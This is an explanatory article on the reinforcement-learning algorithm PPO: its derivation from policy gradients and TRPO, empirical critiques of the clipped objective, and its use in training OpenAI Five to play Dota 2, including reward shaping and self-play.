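# Proximal Policy Optimization from Dota 2 to Language-Model Alignment

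## Policy gradients and the PPO algorithm, up to 2017

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games. OpenAI then used it to train OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions of the team game Dota 2 in 2019. PPO later became the usual optimiser for fine-tuning language models on human preferences. The update rule stayed much the same throughout, but the kind of action and the source of the reward changed, as did, later, the need for the critic, a learned predictor of future reward.

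PPO is a small modification of older methods, so understanding it mostly requires knowing what those methods do and where they fail.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop in which, at each timestep, the learner observes a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, a probability for every possible action (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*). In PPO the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters, written θ.

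In the Atari game Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The state is what the screen shows, the actions are moving the paddle left, moving it right or leaving it alone, and the reward is the points for each broken brick. When a language model answers a question, the state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adding it to the text gives the new state. The reward may arrive only once, after the last token, when a person or a program scores the whole answer. A *rollout* is a stretch of experience from running the policy, such as part of a game or one written answer.

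The *return* from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then on. Usually a *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, shrinks the later ones:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now. The *horizon*, meaning how far ahead rewards still count noticeably, is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps in this case. The discount can mean that early points are worth more in the task itself. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) instead want the undiscounted total and use γ to suppress noise from the distant future, although this ignores real effects that take longer than the horizon to appear.

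Such delays are common. In Breakout the game deducts nothing at the moment the player loses a life; the loss shows up later, as points that never come. Deciding which earlier action deserves the credit or the blame is the *credit assignment problem*, and the critic exists to help with it. The critic is a second network (or a second output of the same one) that estimates the *value* V(s), the expected return from state s if the policy carries on as it is. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The *advantage* is the difference:

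$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the policy averages another 10 points from the current Breakout screen, but 12 if it moves left now. Moving left therefore has an advantage of +2. In the text example, a token has a positive advantage if answers that continue from it score higher on average than answers that continue from the point just before it.

### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods estimate which small change in the policy parameters θ would raise the expected return fastest, make that change, and repeat. The learner can estimate this direction without knowing the rules of the game, even though the return depends on them.

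The expected return is an average over all the rollouts that the policy could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Changing the policy parameters θ changes these probabilities but not the return of any particular rollout. The identity ∇p = p ∇log p turns the gradient of this weighted sum into an average over rollouts of the return times the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. A rollout's probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the states that follow. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. The learner can therefore estimate the gradient from a record of its actions and scores, without a model of the environment.

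Two changes make the estimate less noisy without altering its average. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so those rewards can go. One can also subtract from the return any quantity that depends on the state alone. The probabilities of all actions add up to one, so whatever such a term adds to the gradient through some actions it takes away through others. Subtracting the value V(s) leaves an estimate of the advantage, and the formula becomes

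$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \hat A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t | s_t)$$

where π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, Â_t is the estimated advantage, and the average runs over the n timesteps in a batch of rollouts. A step in this direction makes actions more probable if they turned out better than the policy's own average, and less probable if they turned out worse. Without the subtraction, a game in which all scores are positive would push up every action the policy happened to try, good or bad, and the difference between them would emerge only slowly. According to Schulman and colleagues, weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible.

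### Estimating the advantage

Nobody can observe an advantage, however. A rollout shows one return, which depends on luck and on every later action as well as on the action in question. The critic offers a prediction free of that noise, but the prediction may be wrong. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two. Its building block is the surprise at a single step, the reward that arrived plus the critic's new prediction minus its old one:

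$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The estimate adds up the surprises from step t onward, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ each time:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the one-step temporal-difference error remains, and the estimate relies on the critic for all rewards after the next one. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the observed discounted return minus V(s_t).

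The choice of λ can determine whether training makes a token more or less likely. Suppose a language model writes a three-token answer that earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no discount. The critic predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4 before the first, second and third tokens, so the surprises are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.6. For the middle token, λ = 0 gives an advantage of −0.3, and training makes the token less likely. With λ = 1 the advantage is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3, and with λ = 0.95 it is −0.3 + 0.95 × 0.6 = +0.27, so in both cases training makes the token more likely. Setting λ = 0 assigns the blame correctly if the critic was right that the middle token made the answer worse and the last one repaired it, but if the critic misjudged the unfinished answer, the observed reward is the better guide.

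A low λ adds bias from the critic's systematic mistakes, while a high λ adds variance from the randomness of everything that happened later. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous because more data can average away variance, but even unlimited data does not remove bias, and the policy may settle on a poor solution. A λ below 1 introduces bias only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate, whereas a γ below 1 biases the estimate even with a perfect critic. This fits their finding that the best λ is usually lower than the best γ.

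Their experiments used simulated bodies. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the best results came with λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, with γ between 0.99 and 0.995, and after 1,000 iterations (5.8 days of simulated time) the robot had a fast and stable gait. Relying on the critic alone, with λ = 0, did badly. Having a critic always helped when the robot had to get up off the ground, but λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 performed about the same. PPO later adopted λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. With those values, the weight on later surprises fades over roughly 1/(1 − γλ), or 17 steps, compared with 100 steps for the discount alone.

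### The size of a step, and TRPO

The policy gradient gives the direction of an update but not how large the step should be. In supervised learning, later steps can correct one that was too large because the training data stays the same, but in reinforcement learning the policy collects its own next data. Suppose one update makes the Breakout paddle stay in the left corner with a probability close to 1. The next batch then contains only short, bad games and hardly any moves to the right. The gradient can reinforce only actions that occur in the data, so later updates have little evidence with which to correct the mistake.

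Small steps avoid this but waste experience, because the plain policy gradient justifies only one update per batch. Taking several steps on the same rollouts would help where simulation is slow, but Schulman and colleagues found that doing so with the plain objective often led to destructively large policy changes.

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, had published with four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, two years earlier, gave a principled limit. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact identity: the return of a new policy equals that of the old one plus the old policy's advantages, added up along the states that the *new* policy visits. The learner has no data from those states yet. TRPO substitutes the states that the old policy visited and corrects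 only for the changed action probabilities. The result is a *surrogate objective*, a stand-in for the true return:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p_t}{q_t}\,\hat A_t$$

where p_t is the probability that the new policy gives to the action in the data at step t, and q_t is the old policy's probability for the same action. At the old policy the surrogate has the same slope as the true return, and away from it the two drift apart. The paper proves how fast they can do so. The true return is at least the surrogate's estimate of it minus C times the largest KL divergence between old and new policy in any state. (The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they agree.) Any update that raises this lower bound must improve the policy.

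The bound is too cautious to use directly. Its penalty coefficient is C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest advantage in absolute size. At γ = 0.99 this is 39,600 times ε, so the permitted steps are tiny. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, called the *trust region*. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the average KL divergence below a small number, 0.01 in the robot experiments. Using a limit instead of a penalty gives up part of the proof, as does using the average KL divergence instead of the maximum. TRPO still learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits, while a close relative with a fixed penalty never got the hopper or the walker to move forward. Its results on Atari games were uneven. It scored 20.9 points in Pong against 20.0 for the earlier deep Q-learning, but at best 34.2 in Breakout against 168.

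To stay within its limit on KL divergence, TRPO uses the divergence's curvature to compute a step direction with the conjugate gradient method, then searches along that direction for an acceptable step. Schulman and colleagues objected that this is complicated and doesn't work with networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or share parameters between policy and critic. They wanted to match TRPO's reliability using ordinary gradient steps.

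### The clipped objective

PPO keeps the surrogate and changes how it treats large moves. Its central quantity is the *probability ratio*, the current policy's probability for an action divided by that of the policy that collected the data:

$$r_t = \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

(By custom the letter r stands for both this ratio and the reward.) The ratio is 1 before the first update on a batch. At 1.3 the action has become 30% more probable than it was. PPO maximises

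$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \min\left(r_t\,\hat A_t,\ u_t\,\hat A_t\right)$$

where u_t is the clipped ratio. It equals r_t inside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the nearest end of that range otherwise. The ε here is a setting of the algorithm, unrelated to the one in TRPO's bound, and 0.2 is a typical value. For each timestep PPO computes the ordinary term and the clipped term and keeps the smaller. With ε = 0.2, four cases can arise outside the range:

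| Ratio | Advantage | Ordinary term | Clipped term | PPO keeps | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | stays |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | stays |

When a good action (advantage +2) has already become 30% more probable, the objective stays at 2.4 even if the ratio rises further, so this timestep contributes nothing to the objective's gradient. The same happens when a bad action has already become 30% less probable. In both cases the policy has already moved far enough in the right direction for one batch.

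In the other two rows, the policy has moved the wrong way, making a bad action more probable or a good one less probable. This can happen because all timesteps share one network, so an update that improves the policy at most timesteps may make it worse at a few. PPO keeps the unclipped term in these cases, so the gradient still pushes the ratio back. Without the minimum, clipping would remove that gradient and leave the errors uncorrected. *KLip-PPO*, a 2026 analysis of the clipped objective, describes the result as a one-sided trust region, in which the penalty for a bad action grows without limit as its ratio rises.

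Since every ratio starts at 1, the first gradient step on a fresh batch is the same as it would be with the unclipped surrogate. Clipping can change the update only from the second step on, so it has no effect in a training run that uses each batch for a single step.

### The full algorithm

The policy objective is one of three terms. The critic needs training too, and PPO fits it by minimising the squared error between its prediction and a target, commonly the old prediction plus the estimated advantage. Often there is also an *entropy bonus*. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one, so a small reward for entropy keeps the policy from settling too early. Where policy and critic share a network, PPO maximises all three together:

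$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[L^{\text{CLIP}}_t - c_1\,(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

Here S is the entropy, and c₁ and c₂ are the weights on the value-function loss and the entropy bonus. The Atari experiments set c₁ to 1 and c₂ to 0.01. The paper compared objectives in robot experiments that used separate policy and value networks and no entropy bonus.

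Training then repeats a short loop:

1. Several copies of the environment (N of them) run in parallel under the current policy, for T timesteps each.
2. The algorithm computes an advantage for each of the N × T timesteps with GAE, cutting the sum off at the end of the segment and letting the critic's prediction stand in for whatever would have followed.
3. It shuffles the timesteps into minibatches and takes a gradient step on each, going through the whole batch K times. Each pass is an *epoch*.
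4. It discards the data, and the updated policy becomes the old policy of the next round.

On Atari, PPO ran eight copies of a game for 128 steps each, collecting 1,024 timesteps. It then trained on them for three epochs in minibatches of 256, which gave 12 gradient steps. It reused data more on the robot tasks, where ten epochs over 2,048 timesteps in minibatches of 64 gave 320 gradient steps. Each of those timesteps was used in ten updates, whereas the plain policy gradient would have allowed one. OpenAI Five later ran the same loop at a much larger scale, and in language-model training each token takes the place of a timestep.

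The advantages come from the critic as it stood before the update. Schulman and colleagues point out in the GAE paper that if the critic were first fitted perfectly to the new batch, its prediction errors there would be zero, so every advantage estimate would also be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

The 2017 paper also offers a version without clipping, which subtracts a penalty from the surrogate equal to β times the KL divergence between the old and new policies. No single β suits all tasks, or even all stages of one task, so the algorithm adjusts it after every update, halving β if the divergence was below two thirds of a target value and doubling it if the divergence was more than one and a half times the target. This penalty keeps the policy near its previous version, whereas the KL penalty in later language-model training is based on the distance from a frozen starting model.

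### The 2017 experiments

To choose between these objectives, Schulman and colleagues ran each on seven simulated robot tasks for a million timesteps, with three random seeds per task. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, then averaged them over the 21 runs.

| Objective | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |
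| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

The versions with clipping or a penalty clearly outperformed the version with neither, although that version's average score was negative only because of one task, a running robot called half cheetah, on which it ended far worse than random. The ranking among the versions with clipping or a penalty is much less certain. Clipping at ε = 0.2 beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, with three seeds per task and no error bars. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the score by 0.12, which is more than that lead.

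PPO with ε = 0.2 was then tested against tuned versions of TRPO and four other methods on the same robots, and it outperformed them on almost every robot. PPO also trained a 3D humanoid to run, steer toward a moving target, and get back up while being pelted with cubes.

The Atari results were more mixed than PPO's later reputation suggests. The paper compared PPO on 49 games with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method with a critic, and ACER, a more complicated one that also learns from stored older experience. PPO had the highest average reward over the whole of training, a measure that favours fast learners, in 30 games, compared with 18 for ACER and one for A2C. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games, PPO in 19 and A2C in one, with one tie. The gaps in individual games could be wide: PPO finished Kangaroo with 9,929 points against ACER's 50, and Video Pinball with 37,389 against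 ACER's 156,226. PPO's appeal was that it learned quickly and came close to ACER's final results with a much simpler algorithm.

### Does clipping keep the policy close?

According to the textbook account in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), clipping limits the incentive to move the probability ratio, but limits neither the ratio itself nor the KL divergence. Many descriptions are less careful and present clipping as a limit on how far the new policy can move from the old one. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, a 2026 paper on language-model training, still describes it as enforcing a limit of ε on how far each token's ratio may move from 1.

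Once a timestep's probability ratio crosses the clipping boundary, that timestep stops pushing the ratio outward, but nothing pulls it back, and gradients from other timesteps can move it further through shared parameters. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, measured the largest ratios during training on a simulated humanoid and found them consistently above the supposed limit. They argue that how far the policy moves depends more on the optimiser and its learning rate than on the clipped objective. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, also write that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region and that a policy can step arbitrarily far outside it, with nothing to bring it back.

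The policy can change a lot even when the ratios stay in range. For example, a state might have three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, of which the rollout took the first. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, the ratio for the sampled action is still exactly 1, but the policy will now almost never take the third action. The KL divergence between the old and new policies grows without bound as that action's probability approaches zero.

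How much harm this does depends on the training settings and the size of the network. Engstrom and colleagues found that with well-tuned settings and small networks, PPO's average KL divergence stayed well inside the limit they had given TRPO, despite the runaway ratios. In *Simple Policy Optimization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on six simulated robot tasks and recorded the largest batch-average distance of the ratio from 1. With three-layer policy networks, this distance stayed between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks but reached 2,547 and 3,690 on the other two. With seven layers, it was between 113 and 4,019 on all six, and returns fell on every task, in one case from 5,323 to 1,003. They left the other settings unchanged for the deeper networks, so retuning might have prevented these failures, but a true limit on the ratio would hold without retuning.

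The clipped objective also has a theoretical defence. Tan and colleagues point to work that places it within mirror learning, a family of algorithms that improve steadily in the idealised case. Theorists were still extending such results to realistic conditions in late 2026. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) has to work around the points 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where the objective has no derivative. It splits each update into a smooth part and a distortion weighted by the probability that a sample lies at or beyond the clipping range.

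### Where the lead over TRPO came from

If clipping restrains the policy so loosely, its contribution to PPO's success should be re-examined. Engstrom and colleagues compared OpenAI's published code with the paper and found nine additions that the paper barely mentions or omits. For example, the code rescales rewards by a running measure of their spread, normalises the observations, starts the networks from a special set of weights, lowers the learning rate during training, and clips the critic's changes as well as the policy's. None of these is specific to PPO. TRPO can use nearly all of them, but the TRPO baselines lacked them.

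The researchers therefore trained every combination, with at least 80 agents for each entry:

| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, core algorithm only | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO, core algorithm only | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the additions | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

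Standard PPO outscores bare TRPO, the usual comparison, by 501, 470 and 220 points. Without the additions, PPO trails TRPO by 56 points on the first task and leads by 99 and 88 on the other two, so most of its advantage came from the additions. On the humanoid, TRPO with the additions scored higher than standard PPO.

The last row seems to contradict the 2017 experiment, in which removing the restraint gave −0.39. Different settings explain much of this discrepancy. Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best configuration of the version without clipping and arrived at policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than those of standard PPO. Small steps also keep a policy close to its predecessor, so the two results are consistent. Some restraint is necessary, and clipping is one way to provide it.

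On Walker2d, standard PPO scored 15% higher than PPO without clipping, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore overstates the finding in describing PPO as performing indistinguishably with and without clipping. The experiments also covered only three robot tasks, using networks of two small layers, so the results may not apply to Dota 2 or language models.

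Later work has strengthened the general point about details. The same survey cites a 2021 study in which Andrychowicz and colleagues traced most of the variation in results across 250,000 trained agents to the normalisation of observations, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. It also cites a 2022 catalogue by Huang and colleagues of 37 implementation details needed for a faithful Atari reproduction. The survey gives its highest ranking to how the code treats the end of an episode. If the robot falls over, there is no future reward, so the value of the next state is zero. But the next state still has value when a time limit cuts the episode short, and code that sets that value to zero trains the critic on a false target each time.

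### Replacements for clipping

Researchers have kept proposing substitutes, and most of them aim at the flat part of the objective. Xie and colleagues replace the clipped term with a quadratic penalty:

$$r_t\,\hat A_t - \frac{(r_t - 1)^2}{2\epsilon}\,|\hat A_t|$$

This expression peaks at a ratio of exactly 1 + ε for a good action and 1 − ε for a bad one. In the table's first case, with a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +2, PPO's gradient is zero, but the penalised version has a slope of 2 − (2/0.2) × 0.3 = −1, which pulls the ratio back toward 1.2. In the experiments with seven-layer networks, the penalty kept the average deviation below 0.2 and gave higher returns than PPO on all six tasks. With three layers, PPO was ahead on three of the six, so the benefit appears mainly where clipping had failed.

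In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) applied the same penalty to language models. They compared it on mathematical reasoning with GRPO, a descendant of PPO that keeps the clipping but drops the critic, using models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They varied how many times each batch was used for updates. The clipped version became unstable at around eight uses and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations, while the penalised version remained stable for longer. Both had about the same accuracy on the test problems. When each batch is used for only one update, the two methods are identical, as the argument about the first gradient step implies.

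They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on human preferences, with another critic-free method as the baseline. The penalty raised the score from 7.3 to 11.3 on a benchmark that corrects for answer length, but the score fell slightly, from 18.2 to 17.1, on the uncorrected version.

Other proposals from 2026 change different parts of PPO. *OR Else* (2026) treats the flat region as intended and criticizes only the abrupt change of slope at its edge. Its smooth replacement uses the logarithm of the ratio and only the sign of the advantage. Using only the sign may have a drawback. When Xie and colleagues tested a different sign-only objective, ratios reached the boundary sooner but the surrogate improved less. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) proposes a geometric alternative to the fixed range, meant to stop language models from losing their variety of behaviour during training. *Group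 Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates TRPO's improvement bound for a prompt and a complete answer and, like TRPO, explicitly limits the average KL divergence.

Tan and colleagues kept PPO's clipped objective but changed how the result of each round of updates is applied. Standard PPO adopts that result in full. They treated it as a direction and tuned how far to move, which let them set the step size separately from the width of the clipping range. Against a PPO baseline tuned with 600 trials per task, this one extra setting improved results by 5 to 10% on two families of test environments and made no difference on a third.

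## Dota 2 as a learning task, and the matches of 2017 to 2019

The robot tasks and Atari games in the 2017 paper mostly reward good play within seconds. In Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map for about 45 minutes, the reward often takes longer to arrive, which was part of the game's appeal. OpenAI (2019) later explained that it had wanted a problem existing methods could not solve, so that working on it would force the development of better ones. Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer, gave The Outline another reason, which was that Dota runs without pause, like the real world, while chess and Go give a computer time to stop and think.

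OpenAI expected the five-a-side game to require new ideas such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy sets goals that last for many steps and another chooses the individual actions. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) also names behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy human players, as a place to start, and the company had already downloaded 5.8 million expert games for this. Outside OpenAI, Alex Irpan wrote in August 2017, in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, that the full game was beyond current approaches.

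OpenAI Five used neither hierarchical learning nor cloning. By June 2018 a scaled-up version of PPO, starting from random parameters, was beating amateur teams, which OpenAI (2018) said it had not expected. The discount gave future rewards a half-life of five minutes, compared with half a second at most in the PPO paper. Irpan was most surprised that PPO could handle such a long horizon, which he had thought would require something more. He had attributed AI capabilities about equally to hardware and software, but now leaned toward 60–40 in favour of hardware. The team had long assumed that hardware mattered more. In Y Combinator's interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros*, one member said that scaling up algorithms they had already implemented was usually the fastest way to improve.

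OpenAI concluded in 2019 that scale was the fundamental improvement it had needed. That is a fair comment on the learning algorithm, but people also designed the reward, scripted some of the decisions and left out parts of the game.

### The task in numbers

Each player controls one *hero*, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the *ancient*, a building in the enemy's base. Computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* march toward each base along paths defended by towers. Players earn gold by killing creeps or heroes and spend it on equipment. Much of the strategy is deciding when to fight and when to collect gold.

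The game runs at 30 frames per second, and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, which comes to about 20,000 decisions in a typical game. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the project's main technical account, compare this with two older test games:

| | Chess | Go | Dota 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per game | 80 | 150 | about 20,000 |
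| Values observed at each decision | about 1,000 | about 6,000 | about 16,000 |
| Available actions | 35 | 250 | 8,000 to 80,000 |

For each action in Dota, the policy first picks a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. About eight of these were available at a time in the games against the world champions. The policy then picks whatever details the action needs: one of 189 units as a target, one of 81 points on a small grid, and a delay of zero to three frames. Multiplying the options gives the large numbers in the table, which vary with the hero's spells and items. The count somewhat exaggerates the difficulty because many of the combinations barely differ. Moving to one grid point is much like moving to the next, and the agent never learned to use the delay.

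Hidden information is a more serious difficulty. A team sees only the areas around its own units and buildings, so a good player has to infer where unseen enemies are and what they are planning. When an enemy hero disappears from view, OpenAI Five still receives the hero's last visible data and the time since it was last seen.

### Five copies of one network

A policy that used only the current observation would have no record of anything no longer in view. OpenAI Five therefore used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of neural network that carries a state from each step to the next. At every decision, the LSTM combined the new observation with its previous state, and the policy and the critic both took the result as input. The final network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in a single LSTM layer of 4,096 units.

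According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), training traced errors back through this memory for only 16 timesteps, or 2.1 seconds of play, although a game could last an hour. Rewards beyond that window could still influence the policy through the critic's predictions.

Five copies of the network play together, each controlling one hero. They have identical parameters but separate internal states. Teammates in Dota share vision, so the five observations are almost the same. An additional input identifies the hero each copy controls, and without it the copies would have little basis for acting differently.

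The copies could not send each other messages, but Irpan noted that they hardly needed to, because each copy sees the full condition of its teammates. For example, a copy can tell that a teammate has cast a spell when the teammate loses mana (the energy that spells consume) and the spell becomes temporarily unavailable. The final network also pooled a quarter of the processed observations across the five copies, so that each could use the few inputs that differed between them. William "Blitz" Lee, a former professional who played against an early version, said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy".

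### A reward for more than winning

With a reward only for victory, credit assignment would have to span some 20,000 decisions. OpenAI instead used a *shaped* reward, which also pays for intermediate results that experienced players consider good. The team chose the weights at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes. Some of them were:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
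|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | the hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero who makes the kill |

A kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which the reward function counts separately, so the −0.6 penalty for the kill itself only reduces the total reward.

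The first of three adjustments to the reward subtracts the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward. If both teams collect gold at the same rate without fighting, neither gains any reward, so self-play cannot settle into a truce that rewards both teams.

A second adjustment reduces rewards as the game goes on. Heroes become far more powerful as they collect equipment, so the late game produces more gold and more kills, and without a correction the learning would concentrate on that phase. The adjustment therefore multiplies all rewards except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for every ten minutes played. A barracks or 1,000 gold is worth 6 at the start but only about 1.3 after half an hour, while winning is still worth 5.

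The third is *team spirit*, which determines how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero earns ρ_i individually and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1 - \tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

where τ is the team spirit, between 0 and 1. At 0 each hero keeps its own rewards, and at 1 all five receive the average.

Suppose one hero dies holding off the enemy (−1) while a teammate collects 500 gold (+3), and the other three earn nothing. The team average is 0.4. With τ = 0, the first hero receives −1, so training discourages the sacrifice even though the team gained from it. With τ = 0.3, the hero still receives −0.58. Its reward becomes positive only above τ = 0.71, and at τ = 1 it is 0.4, the same as everyone else's.

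Full sharing matches the goal of the game, since the team wins or loses together, but it makes early learning harder. A hero that has just learned to collect gold would receive only a fifth of the reward for it, mixed with a fifth of whatever its four teammates earned or lost at the same moment. Less sharing gives each hero a clearer signal about its own actions, so OpenAI started training OpenAI Five with τ at 0.3 and later raised it to 1.

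To test such choices, Berner and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating calculated from games against reference agents of known strength. On their scale, random play scores 0, the agent that beat the world champions scores 254, and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. In small training runs, τ = 0 was fastest for agents below about 125 points, while τ = 0.5 was fastest by 150 and 175. The trend supports raising τ, but the researchers did not test whether full sharing is best for a highly skilled agent.

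The researchers also removed the intermediate rewards and rewarded the agent only for the result of the game. It still reached a TrueSkill of 155, compared with about 100 for a scripted bot that could beat beginners, but it learned far more slowly than with the shaped reward. After watching its games, the researchers judged that it was weak in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. In an earlier test, a one-against-one bot rewarded only for the result took about ten times as long to train as with shaping and ended at the level of semi-professionals, below the best version with shaping.

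PPO could therefore learn a good deal of Dota from the result alone. But 155 is far below 254, and nobody ran the experiment at full scale, so it is unknown whether an agent without shaping could have reached professional level. In theory, an agent that maximises the shaped reward also may not maximise its chance of winning. Some forms of reward shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but this one only loosely resembles them.

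### Self-play

OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, which gave it an opponent of suitable strength at every stage. In the first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours of training, the agent had picked up basic ideas such as collecting gold, and after several days it was consistently using simple human strategies.

A policy that plays only against its latest version can learn to beat that version but lose the ability to beat earlier ones, so training may go in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. OpenAI Five therefore played 80% of its games against the current policy and 20% against past versions.

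The system chose these past opponents according to how useful they still were. Each past version i had a quality score q_i, and the probability p_i of choosing it was proportional to e raised to the power q_i. Every ten iterations the current policy joined the pool with a score equal to the highest already there. If the current policy then lost to a past version, that version's score stayed the same. If it won, the score fell:

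$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i}$$

where N is the number of past versions. Dividing by p_i makes up for the fact that some opponents play rarely: a version with a tenth of the chance of being chosen loses ten times as much from each defeat. On average, then, a score falls in proportion to how often the current policy beats that version, and easy opponents drop out while difficult ones remain. When the agent was improving quickly, the system seldom chose old versions. Later in training it drew on a much wider range of them, a sign that progress had slowed.

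Past versions of the agent play in the style it taught itself, but people may play differently. OpenAI ran into this problem in March 2017, when its first agent beat other bots but became confused against humans. The team then randomised properties such as the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began to beat people. Training for OpenAI Five kept these variations and added others. For example, the agent at first could not beat Roshan, a powerful monster whose defeat brings valuable rewards, and risked learning never to go near it. The team therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in training games, so that the agent sometimes won and could discover the rewards. The team also assigned heroes to parts of the map and penalised them for leaving, but a later test showed that this had provided little benefit.

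### The one-against-one bot of 2017

The project's first public success was in Dota's one-against-one format, a much smaller game in which a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower (Synced, 2018). In the second week of August 2017, OpenAI's bot beat the leading professionals Arteezy 10–0 and SumaiL 6–0. On 11 August it beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International, Dota's annual world championship. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) stressed that the bot had learned from scratch, without copying people or searching through future moves.

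Elon Musk, then a backer of OpenAI, called the game "vastly more complex" than chess and Go (Morris, 2017). This fits the full game better than the version the bot had played. Irpan suspected that the bot could play only one hero against the same hero, and doubted that it involved many breakthroughs. He correctly guessed that it used a shaped reward, and he named PPO as the probable algorithm. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* objected that the bot received exact distances through a software interface, while humans have to judge them by eye. Brockman replied that the achievement was how the bot had learned, since earlier bots had relied on records of human victories.

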